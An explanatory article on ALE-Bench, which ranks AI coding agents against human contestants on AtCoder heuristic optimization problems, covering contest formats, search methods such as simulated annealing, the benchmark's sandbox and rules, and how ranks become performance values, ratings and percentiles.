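# ALE-Bench: scoring AI agents by rank against human contestants in AtCoder heuristic contests

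## Heuristic programming contests and the problems they set

ALE-Bench, short for ALgorithm Engineering Benchmark, tests how well AI systems write programs for 40 optimization problems whose best possible answers are unknown. Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, and AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, published it in June 2025. Human programmers had already competed on all 40 problems in the AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC) series, so an AI system's result can be ranked on the original human leaderboard. Sakana AI used such rankings in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* to claim that its own agent was in the "top 6.8% of humans". The value of such a claim depends first on what the humans were competing at.

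### Contests with and without a right answer

In most programming contests a submission is either right or wrong. On Codeforces, a website that hosts such contests, each problem has an intended solution and the organizers know what a correct output looks like. A program earns nothing unless it produces a correct output for every test within the time limit. According to *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024), many of the tests involve hidden edge cases, which a contestant has to foresee from the problem statement.

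An AHC problem has no answer key. AtCoder's page for its *Introduction to Heuristics Contest* told beginners that people usually compute an optimal solution in its regular contests, while in this one they search for better solutions. A heuristic, in this sense, is a method that tends to find good solutions without guaranteeing the best one.

These problems usually have no answer key because they are NP-hard. An efficient method for solving an NP-hard problem, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input's size, would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP, a very large class that includes many scheduling, routing and packing tasks. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some instances of NP-hard problems can still be solved. Specialists have found provably optimal solutions to particular routing problems with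 tens of thousands of stops, but this took a great deal of computing time, and a contest program has only a few seconds. The organizers can measure how good a timetable or a route is, but they generally cannot tell how much better it could be, so they grade the programs against each other.

AtCoder started its heuristic contest series in March 2021. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *ALE-Bench*, count 49 rated contests up to May 2025, with roughly 10 to 18 a year and typically about 1,000 entrants in each. Each contest has one new problem. Subjects include routing, planning, puzzles, controlling several agents at once, and inference from uncertain data. A program typically has 2 to 10 seconds to run on each input case.

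Contests are either short, lasting about four hours, or long, lasting one to two weeks. In a short contest, a standard technique sometimes gets a contestant close to a strong score. Success in a long contest often depends on a slower cycle of experiment and revision.

In both formats contestants climb the leaderboard by resubmitting. AtCoder's rules for AHC012, a short contest, don't penalize resubmission but require five minutes between submissions, which allows about 48 in four hours. Contestants can also test on their own machines as often as they like, because AtCoder provides an input generator. In *コンテスト全体の解説* (an explanation of a whole contest), the contestant arr28 lists the score after each change to a program for a four-hour AHC. The first real idea raised the score from 167,612 to 204,033, and the next four changes together added about 2%. arr28 finished 448th, then kept working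 on the program after the contest and reached a score that would have placed 247th.

### A delivery problem: AHC006

AtCoder (2021) set the problem "Food Delivery" on 14 November 2021, as AHC006, a short contest with a limit of 2 seconds per case. The setting is a square map, 800 units on a side, with an office at the centre. There are 1,000 orders, and each consists of a restaurant and a customer at random points at least 100 units apart. The program must choose exactly 50 orders and print a route for one courier, who starts and ends at the office and visits each chosen restaurant at some point before its customer. He can carry any number of dishes at once. Distance is the horizontal plus the vertical difference between two points, as on a street grid, and T is the total length of the route. The score for one case is

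score = round(10⁸ / (1000 + T)),

and the scores for 100 cases add up to the total. If the program fails on even one case, the whole submission scores zero.

Sakana AI puts the number of possible combinations at roughly 10²⁰⁰, but a full count gives about 10²²⁸. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the orders, and for each choice about 10¹⁴³ ways to arrange the 100 stops with every restaurant before its customer. A program that checked a billion routes a second could check only two billion in the two-second time limit.

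A crude program could take the first 50 orders on the list and serve them one at a time. Two random points on the map are about 533 units apart on average, and the route has 101 legs, so T comes to around 54,000. Choosing orders whose restaurant and customer are both near the office roughly halves every leg. The large gain comes from the courier's unlimited bag, which lets him collect all 50 dishes first, always going to the nearest unvisited restaurant, and then deliver them in the same way. This is a greedy method, meaning that at each step the program takes whatever looks best at that moment and never revises that choice. The first three lengths below are rough estimates from the way AtCoder generates the inputs, and the last is a plausible figure for a well-refined program.

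| Program | T | Score per case | Total over 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 orders, one at a time | 54,000 | 1,818 | 181,800 |
| 50 orders near the office, one at a time | 27,000 | 3,571 | 357,100 |
| The same orders, greedy route | 7,000 | 12,500 | 1,250,000 |
| Refined choice and route | 5,000 | 16,667 | 1,666,700 |

In the last two rows, 10⁸ / 8,000 is 12,500, and 10⁸ / 6,000 is 16,666.67, which rounds to 16,667. Because T is in the denominator, the same reduction in length adds more points on a short route. Cutting 100 units adds 3 points on a route of 54,000 and 282 points on a route of 6,000. Contestants with good programs therefore compete over small reductions, which they must find on 100 different maps.

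### Simulated annealing and beam search

To improve on the greedy route, the program has to revise it. Suppose the courier starts at the office and visits three restaurants on the same street, at distances of 100, 20 and 200 units from the office, in that order. He walks 100 + 80 + 180 = 360 units. If the program swaps the first two stops, he walks 20 + 80 + 100 = 200. On a route of 7,000 units, saving 160 raises the score from 12,500 to 12,755. A swap changes only a few legs, so the program can compute its effect almost instantly and try a huge number of them in two seconds.

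The simplest way to use these changes is hill climbing, in which the program keeps a change if the route gets no longer and otherwise undoes it. Sooner or later it arrives at a route that no single small change can shorten, although a quite different route may be much better. Simulated annealing is a way out of this trap. AtCoder (2025) used a task with the same name and limits as AHC006 in a training round for beginners, and the lecturer takumi152 (2025), in *AtCoder Heuristic First-step Vol.1 講義スライド(山登り法・焼きなまし法編)*, taught the method on a restaurant-delivery route. It differs from hill climbing in one step. When a change makes the route longer by Δ, the program still accepts it with probability

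p = e^(−Δ/τ),

where τ is a number called the temperature (the name comes from annealing in metalwork, where a smith heats a metal and lets it cool slowly). The temperature falls as time passes. If t is the fraction of the time already used, takumi152's rule is τ = τ_start^(1−t) · τ_end^t. With the lecture's example values, a start at 1,000 and an end at 10, the chances of accepting a worse route are as follows.

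| Time used | Temperature | Route longer by 10 | Route longer by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99% | 90% |
| Half | 100 | 90% | 37% |
| All | 10 | 37% | 0.005% |

Early on, the program accepts almost any change, and towards the end it behaves much like hill climbing. Contestants have to find the two temperatures by trial, and the best values vary with the problem.

The solutions the method can reach also depend on the kinds of change it tries, which contestants call neighbour moves. In takumi152's lesson, the 50 orders stay fixed and the program changes only the sequence of stops. If one of the chosen customers lives in a far corner, reordering the stops can't remove the detour, but a move that replaces that order with another can. Another useful move reverses a stretch of the route, though the program must then check that no customer now comes before the matching restaurant. More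 complex moves take longer to evaluate, so the program can try fewer of them in two seconds. Much of the skill in these contests lies in managing this trade-off and in making each move faster to compute.

An AI agent won a later contest, AHC058, against 804 human participants in December 2025, according to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*. Contestants had to buy and upgrade machines to end up with as many apples as possible. In *AHC 058 解説*, the problem's writer, itigo (2025), described a series of solutions and the rank each would have earned. A simple greedy program would have placed 680th. Simulated annealing over the sequence of purchases would have placed 46th, with nearly twice the score. The annealing program timed upgrades well but was poor at choosing which line of machines to invest in, a weakness itigo proposed to address with a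 greedy rule. The best solution in the series would have placed 5th.

Beam search builds a solution step by step, as a greedy method does, rather than revising a complete one. Unlike a greedy method, it keeps several partial solutions at each step. For the delivery problem, it might hold the 100 most promising beginnings of a route, extend each by every possible next stop, and keep the best 100 results. The number kept is the beam width, and with a width of one the method is greedy. A wider beam retains more beginnings that look slightly worse now but turn out better later, though each step takes more computation.

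The hard part of a beam search is scoring partial solutions. In *コンテスト全体の解説*, Rafbill describes the program that took second place in AHC021, where contestants sorted numbered balls in a pyramid by swapping neighbours. A greedy method moved the balls up in ascending order. Rafbill built a beam search on this method and scored each partly sorted pyramid by the rows the balls were in, with a bonus of 1,000 for every ball already in place.

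takumi152 gives beginners a question that helps explain which method suits a problem: if one part of a solution changes, how much of the rest changes with it? In a delivery route the effect stays local, and annealing works well. In the pyramid an early swap changes the starting position for every later swap, so it is natural to build the solution from front to back. Some problems need neither annealing nor beam search. In *日本橋ハーフマラソン 2026冬 (AtCoder Heuristic Contest 060)*, tomerun (2026) says that contest's problem was chosen partly because contestants could score quite well without either method, and partly because large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind AI chatbots, did very badly when left to handle the whole task.

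### Why the benchmark's authors wanted such problems

Pass/fail problems had long been the usual way to test AI systems at competitive programming, but by 2025 they were becoming less useful. In November 2024, Veličković and colleagues wrote that the highest reported Codeforces rating of any AI system was below 1,900, while the strongest human's was above 4,000. About seven months later, Imajuku and colleagues wrote that LLMs already rivalled advanced human contestants on pass/fail benchmarks. They also saw signs of saturation, with scores getting so close to the maximum that they would soon no longer distinguish between systems.

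A score-based problem, by contrast, can still distinguish between systems after one has beaten every human entrant, because a better program can still raise the raw score, although a rank on the human leaderboard cannot rise above first. Imajuku and colleagues also wanted to test whether an AI system can keep improving its own work over a long period, which a short problem with one right answer hardly tests. People in a long contest think, test and accumulate insights for a week or more, and their scores rise as they go.

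Imajuku and colleagues also argue that AHC tasks mirror industrial problems in package delivery, crew scheduling, factory planning and power grid balancing. The tasks do resemble these problems, but they can leave out a lot. The courier in AHC006 has no deadlines, traffic or load limit, and receives all the orders in advance. Skill at contest problems is probably necessary for solving the industrial ones, but that alone does not establish that a good contest rank predicts success on them.

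Imajuku and colleagues know of only one earlier study of AI on score-based contests, by Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It concerns Hash Code, a team contest that Google used to run. For each problem, the researchers themselves wrote the frame of a greedy program, usually about 200 lines of Python, and left open the scoring function, which rates each possible next step. The initial function could simply give every option the same value. They then ran FunSearch, a system in which an LLM proposes new versions of a piece of code, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the best versions go into the LLM's prompt for the next round.

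They applied this to all eight online qualification rounds from 2015 to 2022. None of the hand-written programs reached the top percentile with its basic scoring function, but with the evolved functions they reached it in every round and beat the best human team in five. Two hours of evolution, about 10,500 programs on average, would have been enough to qualify for the finals in all but two rounds.

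These results are weaker evidence of what AI can do unaided than the ranks suggest, because people designed the programs and the LLM improved one function inside them. Hash Code teams also submitted answers to a few inputs they could see, and Veličković and colleagues treated each input as a separate problem with its own scoring function. A program in an AHC, by contrast, has to handle inputs its author has never seen. The LLM's training data may also have included old Hash Code solutions, although the researchers gave it only their own code and never the problem statement. To address possible contamination, they added a variant of AHC039, a contest held after the model's release, and report a clear improvement there as well.

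In the Hash Code data, the human percentile that corresponds to a given share of the winner's score also varies by year. A team with 60% of the winner's score would have finished below the 30th percentile in 2018 but reached the 90th in 2022. Veličković and colleagues attribute the shift to the contest's growing popularity, which brought in many low-scoring teams from 2019 onward.

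## How ALE-Bench reproduces a contest

A rank among human contestants is most meaningful when the AI system worked under the same conditions they did. ALE-Bench therefore runs an agent in a software copy of the contest and gives it only what a contestant would get: the problem statement, some tools and a deadline.

### The 40 problems

Imajuku and colleagues chose 40 of the 49 rated contests, 23 short and 17 long, all with problems that AtCoder had created itself. Nearly all the short contests lasted four hours, though one lasted three and a half and another six. The long ones lasted 199 to 367 hours, or about 8 to 15 days. The researchers' conference poster lists routing, puzzles, packing, scheduling, network design and games among the subjects.

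AtCoder supplied a statement, a scorer, a visualizer and a leaderboard for each problem. The statement is in English and Japanese, with any images. The scorer is a program that checks a contestant's output and computes the score. The visualizer draws the output, such as the courier's route on the map in the food delivery problem. The leaderboard contains the human results, which the software uses to work out an agent's rank. ALE-Bench includes the scorer's source code, which contestants can't normally read. Imajuku and colleagues consider this a minor advantage for AI systems, because the visualizer given to contestants reproduces much of the scorer.

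The full version of ALE-Bench has all 40 problems, and the lite version has 10, five from short contests and five from long ones. A co-author who helps run the AHC picked the 10 to be relatively difficult and to cover a range of genres, so an agent's average on them may differ from its average on all 40. Imajuku and colleagues intended the full version for close comparison with humans and the lite version for comparing agents with each other, but Sakana AI's "top 6.8% of humans" result comes from the lite version.

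The lite version also uses fewer test inputs for long contests, but keeps every hidden case for short ones. The final ranking in a long contest is based on thousands of hidden cases, and the lite version keeps the first 10%. To make the ranks comparable, the framework uses a leaderboard rebuilt from the human results on those same cases. With a tenth as many cases, random variation among them moves the average score about three times as much (√10 ≈ 3.2).

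### One session, from start to submission

ALE-Bench calls an agent's attempt at one problem a session. The poster shows a session in four lines of Python. The first two load the library and open the session, the third gets a program from the agent, and the fourth submits it and returns a rank and a performance value. Most agents do much more between opening the session and submitting.

Opening the session starts a clock that runs in real time for as long as the original contest lasted, which is four hours for the food delivery problem. The agent can read the problem statement at any point, along with details such as the time and memory limits, whether a high or low score is better, and whether the problem is reactive (the program exchanges messages with the judge as it runs).

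The agent can test a program it has written. If the program doesn't compile, the agent gets the compiler's error message. Otherwise it gets a result for each input case, with the score, the program's output, the time and memory used, and a verdict. The verdict shows whether the program crashed, exceeded a limit or produced an invalid answer. An "accepted" verdict means only that the answer was valid. For example, if a courier must visit each of 50 restaurants before the matching customer, a route that does so is accepted even if it is ten times longer than necessary.

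The standard test run is the public evaluation, which uses 50 fixed cases in the full version and five in the lite version. Because the cases stay the same, a higher score can't come from an easier set. But an agent that keeps adjusting its program to the same cases may end up with one that suits those cases better than others. To guard against this, the agent can generate new cases from a random seed, a number that determines every random choice in the input. The same generator produced the hidden cases, so the agent can practise on as many similar cases as it has time for. The lite version's five public cases are therefore not much of a restriction, and ALE-Agent judged its programs on 50.

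Test runs use up session time. With a limit of two seconds per case, running 50 cases one after another takes up to 100 seconds, so a four-hour session allows at most 144 full test runs. Imajuku and colleagues ran up to 13 cases in parallel, which cut the time per test run to about 10 seconds and raised the maximum to about 1,440. The model also needs time to write each program, so the actual number of runs is lower.

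The agent can also use a visualizer to see what its program does, either in a still image or on an interactive web page. A wasteful detour in a delivery route, for example, can be easier to spot in a picture than in a list of coordinates. However, Imajuku and colleagues ran most of their tests with text only, and none of their standard prompts included the images from the problem statements. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how much an agent could gain from seeing its solutions.

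At the end, the agent chooses one program for the private evaluation. In the full version, this evaluation uses the same hidden cases that decided the original contest. The framework combines the scores, finds where the total would have ranked on the human leaderboard, and closes the session, so the agent gets no second attempt.

### The machine that runs the programs

Every program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with one CPU and 2 GiB of memory. Imajuku and colleagues built it with Docker, a tool that packages software with the system files it needs, so that other researchers can run the same setup. The sandbox imitates the 2023 version of AtCoder's judging system. ALE-Bench requires this version for every problem, including those from 2021, and allows programs in C++, Python and Rust. AtCoder doesn't publish every detail of its judge, such as how it measures time and memory,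 so Imajuku and colleagues can't guarantee that the sandbox behaves identically in every case.

The rules also specify the processor, an Intel Xeon Platinum 8375C at 2.90 GHz or one with equivalent performance. AtCoder's 2023 system used the 8375C, and anyone can rent a machine with one from Amazon. Researchers who use a different processor may report their results but must describe the hardware.

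Simulated annealing normally runs until the time limit, so a faster processor lets it try more changes. Suppose a program tries 10 million changes to the courier's route in two seconds. On a machine that runs 20% slower, it tries 8 million. It still passes through every temperature but tries fewer changes at each, so the final route tends to be slightly longer and the same code tends to score lower.

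A slow machine can also cause a much larger loss. If a beam search uses a fixed beam width and normally finishes just within the time limit, a small slowdown may push it over. In the food delivery contest, exceeding the limit results in a total score of zero.

Researchers can cause this problem themselves by running too many tests at once, because programs that share a processor core slow each other down. Imajuku and colleagues ran at most 52 programs at a time on a machine with 64 physical cores. A program cannot gain time by splitting its work across several cores, because the official running time is the larger of elapsed time and total processor time.

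### What an agent may and may not do

Once the agent has received the problem statement, nobody may help it, except to restart it after a technical failure such as a network outage. The rule doesn't limit what people build into the agent beforehand. ALE-Agent's prompts, for example, contain expert advice on simulated annealing and beam search. A rank therefore measures both the model and its designers' preparation. This isn't obviously unfair, since human contestants also arrive with years of practice.

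The agent may use public code libraries and its own libraries, but it may not reuse code that is recognizably another contestant's complete AHC submission. It may search the web for general programming ideas, but it may not open websites that contain "AtCoder", "AHC" or the exact name of the problem, since these could lead it to existing solutions. This rule doesn't address what the model learned from such pages during training, so contamination requires a separate check.

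Agents also may not use the hidden cases or individual contestants' detailed scores. Researchers run the private evaluation on machines they control, so these restrictions depend partly on the researchers' honesty. In a live contest, AtCoder keeps the hidden cases on its own servers.

The most generous rule lets the agent use unlimited computing power while it develops its program. Only the program it submits has to run within the contest's limits. According to Sakana AI, a person might refine a program a dozen times at most in a four-hour contest, while in the same time current AI systems can make about 100 revisions and ALE-Agent generates hundreds or even thousands of candidate programs. A good rank therefore shows what a system can achieve before the deadline with unlimited computing power, but not that it learns as much from each attempt as a person does.

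### Where the copy differs from the contest

Several other conditions differ between the original contests and the benchmark, and they do not all favour the same side.

| Condition | Human contestants | AI agents in ALE-Bench | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live leaderboard | Visible during the contest | Not available | Humans |
| Scores on hidden cases | After each submission | Only at the end | Humans |
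| Time for long contests | 199 to 367 hours | The same under the rules, but four hours in the authors' refinement and agent tests | Humans |
| Hardware | Slightly slower before summer 2023 | The 2023 system for every problem | AI agents |
| Languages and libraries | Those available at the time | The 2023 versions for every problem | AI agents |
| Published methods | Those known at the time | Also those published since | AI agents |

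The leaderboard gives contestants an idea of what scores are possible. If a contestant's food delivery program scores 357,000 and someone else's scores 1,250,000, the contestant knows that small adjustments won't close the gap and that there must be a much better way to plan the route. Some contestants can infer the approach from the score. AtCoder treats the minute-by-minute leaderboard data as confidential, so the benchmark leaves it out, and Imajuku and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the agent's task slightly harder.

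The second row matters most in short contests. When a human submits a program, AtCoder runs it on a hidden set of 50 to 300 cases and reports the score. That same set decides the final ranking in a short contest, while a long contest uses a separate, larger set. The food delivery contest counted each contestant's highest score and had no further test, so contestants could try several programs on the deciding cases and keep the best result. An agent has to choose its program without seeing a score on those cases.

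A rough calculation suggests how much this is worth. If a contestant's program averages a total of 1,666,700 points over the 100 delivery maps, and its random choices make its score on each map vary independently by about 1%, the total varies by about 0.1%, or 1,667 points. The best of ten submissions would then average about 2,600 points above the mean, a gain of 0.15% with no improvement to the program. This small gain could be worth a few places where scores are close. Imajuku and colleagues do not list this difference among the benchmark's limitations.

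The time difference is far larger, although it comes from the experiments and not the benchmark itself. Run one after another at full length, the 40 contests would last about 177 days. Imajuku and colleagues stopped their refinement and agent tests after four hours, even on problems that people had worked on for up to 15 days. The rules allow this because agents may submit early, but it makes the results on long contests a poor guide to what an agent could do with the full period. A longer run might help a great deal, or the agent might stop finding improvements after the first few hours.

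Imajuku and colleagues tested one of the three advantages for AI agents in the table, the change of judging system. About half of the 40 problems come from contests held before the summer of 2023, when AtCoder still used older and slightly slower machines. They reran some old solutions in the newer environment, found little change in scores or ranks, and concluded that the effect is minor. This is plausible, since a program that has already searched for two seconds usually gains little from slightly more searching. But they do not report how many solutions they reran or how large the changes were, so it is hard to tell whether the effect would matter for an agent near a percentile boundary.

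ALE-Bench did not measure the benefit of newer methods. An agent working on a contest from March 2021 can use algorithms and implementations that nobody had published at the time, which probably makes a given score easier to reach. The effect would be hard to isolate, because agents could also do better on older problems if the models had seen more discussion of them in training.

AtCoder switched to a new judge system with different languages and libraries on 1 November 2025, according to its *Launch of the New Judge System* (2025). An agent that enters a live contest now therefore runs its programs in a different environment from the one ALE-Bench copies in its published rules.

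Imajuku and colleagues planned to add new problems, partly to limit the risk that models had already seen the old ones, but in June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI benchmarks, still described a set of 40. Researchers have changed how they use the benchmark more than they have changed the set. In the basic setting on Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), as updated in March 2026, a model produces 15 responses and is represented by the one with the median score on 50 local cases. Other settings allow up to 16 rounds of refinement. These settings limit the number of attempts, while human contestants are limited only by time.

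## From raw score to rank, performance, rating and percentile

Suppose an agent's food delivery program scores 1,666,700 points on the hidden cases. That total means little to anyone who doesn't know the problem, and it makes no sense to average it with a score from a packing or scheduling contest. ALE-Bench turns the total into a rank among the human entrants, and the rank into a performance value. It then combines the values from all the problems and compares the result with the records of human contestants to get a percentile. There are two ways to combine the values, and they can give the same agent very different percentiles.

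### From test cases to a rank

On most problems the total is the sum of the scores on the hidden cases, as in the food delivery contest. A plain sum works badly when some cases produce much larger scores than others. If a big map is worth thousands of points and a small one is worth tens, a contestant can almost ignore the small map.

Some contests therefore rescale the score on each case before adding the scores together. In AHC016, a program's value for a case is its score divided by the best score any participant achieved on that case. AHC017 rewards low scores, so the value is the lowest score on the case divided by the program's own. In AHC025, the value depends only on the program's rank among all participants on that case.

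The choice can change which program wins. In the invented example below, program A scores 9,000 on one case and 10 on another, while program B scores 8,500 and 40. The best human scores are 10,000 and 50. Many people score between 8,500 and 9,000 on the first case, so B ranks far below A there.

| Scoring rule | Program A | Program B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 9,000 + 10 = 9,010 | 8,500 + 40 = 8,540 | A |
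| Share of the best score | 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10 | 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65 | B |
| Places (low is better) | 50th + 300th = 350 | 400th + 200th = 600 | A |

On rescaled problems, an agent can also change the humans' totals. Suppose one person scores 100 and 40 on two cases, another scores 70 and 50, and the best scores on those cases are 100 and 50. By the AHC016 rule, the first person's total is 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the second's is 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7. If an agent then scores 200 on the first case, both people's shares on that case halve, their totals become 1.3 and 1.35, and the second person moves ahead. The framework therefore recalculates every human total from the case-by-case scores before ranking the agent.

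The agent's rank is its place in the resulting order. In the food delivery example, if nine people scored more than 1,666,700, the agent is 10th. ALE-Bench ranks each agent only against the humans, so a second agent with a better program doesn't lower the first one's rank.

The human scores are the ones contestants had reached by the deadline. AtCoder lets people keep working on a problem after the contest, and Imajuku and colleagues report that contestants often go on to beat the contest's best score. An agent in first place on the benchmark's leaderboard has therefore beaten what people achieved in four hours or two weeks, but people may do better with more time.

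### From rank to performance

Tenth place among experts is a better result than tenth place among beginners, so AtCoder makes contests comparable by giving each contestant a performance value that accounts for the strength of the field. The method resembles Elo, the chess rating system, which estimates a player's skill from results against opponents of known skill. A contestant's performance is the skill level at which their expected rank would equal the rank they achieved.

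The equation appears in the code of an unofficial browser script that predicts performances while a contest is running, published by keymoon, in *ac-predictor-en*. If r is the rank and Aᵢ is the established level of contestant i, roughly an average of that person's past performances, the script looks for the value X that satisfies

r = 0.5 + Σᵢ 1 / (1 + 6^((X − Aᵢ)/400)).

Each term in the sum is the estimated chance that contestant i beats someone of level X. This chance is 1 in 2 if their levels are equal, 1 in 7 if the contestant is 400 points below X, and 1 in 37 if the contestant is 800 points below.

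In a field of four people with levels of 2,400, 2,000, 1,600 and 1,200, the four terms for X = 2,000 are 0.857, 0.5, 0.143 and 0.027, which add up to 1.527. The expected rank is 2.03, so second place is worth slightly more than 2,000, at about 2,012. First place in the same field is worth about 2,504. keymoon's script finds these values by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers until it is less than a point wide.

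The added 0.5 keeps the value of first place finite. A winner's terms must add up to 0.5, and some level X always achieves this. If they had to add up to zero, no level would be high enough, because every opponent would still have some chance of winning.

The values below show how much each place is worth in a larger field of 1,000 contestants. They assume that every contestant has a level of 1,000, which keymoon's script assigns to people with no record in heuristic contests. AtCoder marks each range of values with a colour.

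| Rank among 1,000 | Performance | Colour | Gain from moving up one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,697 | Orange | – |
| 2 | 2,451 | Orange | 246 |
| 10 | 2,037 | Yellow | 25 |
| 100 | 1,492 | Cyan | 2.5 |
| 500 | 1,000 | Green | 0.9 |
| 900 | 511 | Brown | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | −697 | Gray | 246 |

A difference of one place changes performance far more at either end of the table than in the middle. Near the top, halving the rank number, say from 20th to 10th, adds about 160 points. If everyone in the field had a level of 1,400 instead, every value in the table would be 400 points higher. In real contests, levels vary widely and performance values usually fall between 0 and 3,500.

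The colours are gray below 400, brown from 400, green from 800, cyan from 1,200, blue from 1,600, yellow from 2,000, orange from 2,400 and red from 2,800. Because AtCoder's users know these tiers well, Imajuku and colleagues report the share of problems on which an agent reached 400, 1,600, 2,000 or 2,400. In their table, the average human contestant reaches 400 in 95.7% of contests, 1,600 in 23.8% and 2,000 in 8.5%.

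ALE-Bench looks up the performance value for the agent's rank in the original contest instead of solving the equation for each agent. If the human in 10th place received 2,500, an agent that takes 10th place also receives 2,500. The lookup leaves out the agent's own record, which AtCoder's full calculation would include, but this usually makes little difference. In the field of 1,000 above, an agent with an established level of 2,000 that finished 10th would get about 11 points more from the equation than from the lookup.

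Ties leave gaps in the list of ranks. If three people shared 10th place with a performance of 2,500, the next person was 13th, perhaps with 2,440, and nobody was 11th or 12th. An agent can still take 11th place, for example if the recalculated totals separate the three people who had tied. The benchmark then draws a straight line between the neighbouring values. Rank 11 is a third of the way from 10 to 13, so the agent gets

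2,500 − (1/3) × 60 = 2,480,

and rank 12 would get 2,460. The estimate may be slightly low, since keymoon's script counts three people who share 10th place as 11th, the average of the places they occupy. By that reasoning 2,500 is the proper value for rank 11. But an error of 20 points on one problem changes an average over 40 problems by half a point.

ALE-Bench also treats low performances differently from AtCoder. AtCoder adjusts performances below 400 to keep them positive, and in keymoon's version of the adjustment a raw value of 0 becomes 147. ALE-Bench includes the adjustment in its rating calculation but uses the raw value for performance. If an agent has a raw performance of 0 on one of 40 problems, its average performance is therefore about 4 points lower than it would be with the adjustment.

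### Two ways to combine the results

An agent's average performance is the plain mean of its performance values on all problems. If the agent averages 1,500 on the other 39 problems, a 2,500 in food delivery raises its overall average to 1,525. On a set of ten problems, the same result would raise it to 1,600.

AtCoder ranks its human contestants by rating, which works differently because people choose which contests to enter. A plain average would give strong contestants a reason to avoid unfamiliar problems, or to submit only when a good rank looked likely. AtCoder wanted to prevent this and to encourage contestants to try risky ideas. On its page for AHC002, it told entrants that a poor result would not lower their rating and that they should feel free to take part. Its official Codeforces account, atcoder_official, later described the rating as emphasizing a contestant's best performance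 rather than the average.

*AHC rating calculation* (siman-man, 2023) includes a short unofficial program that shows how the rating system in use at that time worked. The program turns each performance into 100 values. The first equals the performance, the second is about 502 points below it, the third about 796 points below it, and so on. The program then combines the values from all contests, sorts them from high to low and takes a weighted average of the top 100. Each weight is about 17% smaller than the one before, so the top ten values have 85% of the total weight. A poor result adds only low values near the end of the list, where the weights are close to zero.

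This lets us compare a steady agent with an erratic one. The performances in the following table are invented, and the ratings come from siman-man's program.

| Results | Average performance | Rating under the older system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 in all 40 contests | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2,400 in 4 contests, 1,400 in 36 | 1,500 | 2,080 |
| 1,500 in each of 5 contests | 1,500 | 1,244 |

The erratic agent's rating is 580 points higher than the steady agent's, although their averages are identical. The erratic agent's four best results account for almost all of its rating. If it had skipped the other 36 contests, its rating would be only about 13 points lower.

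The last row shows that the rating also rises with the number of contests. Someone who has entered only five contests gets a lower rating than an equally skilled person who has entered 40, because fewer first values fill the top of the list. After a single contest, the rating is about 1,000 points below the performance. An agent that attempts all 40 problems therefore has a rating advantage over most people, even if it is no steadier.

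ALE-Bench uses a newer version of the formula, which AtCoder introduced before AHC041, the first contest of 2025. According to AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System*, each performance now counts for less as time passes after the contest. AtCoder also planned six long and 12 short contests for 2025. To stop the short ones from dominating, it gave each a weight of 0.5 and each long one a weight of 1. All contests up to the end of 2024 kept a weight of 1. The changes affect the exact figures in the table above, but Imajuku and colleagues still say that a single exceptional result can inflate the new rating.

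Giving older contests less weight makes sense for people, whose skill changes over the years. It is harder to justify for an agent that attempts problems from 2021 and 2025 within the same few weeks, because both results reflect its current skill.

Two models with similar average performance can have quite different ratings, because the rating gives good results much more weight than bad ones. Imajuku and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a one-shot setting, where each model stops at its first program that runs correctly. Their average performances were almost the same, 841 for o4-mini-high and 832 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their ratings were 1,194 and 1,373. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a performance of 1,600 on two of the 40 problems, while o4-mini-high never did. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had more results below 400, seven against three, but these had little effect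 on its rating.

Imajuku and colleagues strongly recommend evaluating AI systems by average performance rather than rating, because an exceptional result can inflate the rating and make a system look more capable in general than it is. Their other reason is that every system faces the same fixed set of problems, so the rating adds little information to the average. They include the rating mainly to allow comparison with the numbers AtCoder's users know.

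Average performance is also biased, though less so. Places near the top are worth so many points that a very good rank can outweigh a mediocre one. In the field of 1,000 equal contestants, an agent that finishes 1st in one contest and 500th in another has an average performance of about 1,849, roughly the same as an agent that finishes 22nd in both. The first agent's average rank is about 250th, far worse than that of an agent that finishes 100th twice. Neither average is obviously the correct one, and Imajuku and colleagues recommend also looking at the distribution of performances.

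The average also depends on the mix of short and long contests, unless an agent does equally well on both. In the full version, short contests have 57.5% of the weight. When o4-mini-high refined its programs for four hours per problem, it averaged 1,677 on short contests and 1,307 on long ones, for an overall average of 1,520. With equal weights, the overall average would have been 1,492.

### What the percentiles compare

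The average-performance percentile is based on how many human contestants have an average performance at least as high as the agent's, and the rating percentile does the same with ratings. Sakana AI's claim that its agent reached the top 6.8% refers to the average-performance percentile.

The group consists of users who had entered at least five contests by 1 May 2025. AtCoder recommends this minimum for a reliable rating, since a rating after one or two contests can be far below a person's actual skill. The benchmark's data include 6,139 active users, but most of them had entered fewer than five contests. In the benchmark's software, an average performance of 1,879 corresponds to 150th place and the top 6.8%, which implies that the group has about 2,200 members.

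"Top 6.8% of humans" thus means the top 6.8% of roughly 2,200 people who regularly enter AtCoder's heuristic contests. They include professional experts and many hobbyists of moderate skill, and almost all of them can program far better than the general population. The group is a reasonable standard for these contests, but nobody chose it to represent professional optimization specialists, so the percentile can't measure how an agent compares with people who plan routes or schedules for a living.

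An average performance of 1,411 is in the top 31.2%, but a rating of 1,422 is only in the top 45.5%, because people's ratings also tend to be higher than their average performances. The average human in Imajuku and colleagues' table has an average performance of 1,260 and a rating of 1,414. If an agent's results were as uneven as a typical person's and it had entered about as many contests, the extra weight that ratings give to good results would raise its rating about as much as it raises human ratings, and the agent's two percentiles would be close together.

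o4-mini-high looks much stronger by rating than by average performance. In the four-hour refinement test, its rating of 2,104 put it in the top 11.8% of regular contestants, while its average performance of 1,520 put it in the top 22.3%.

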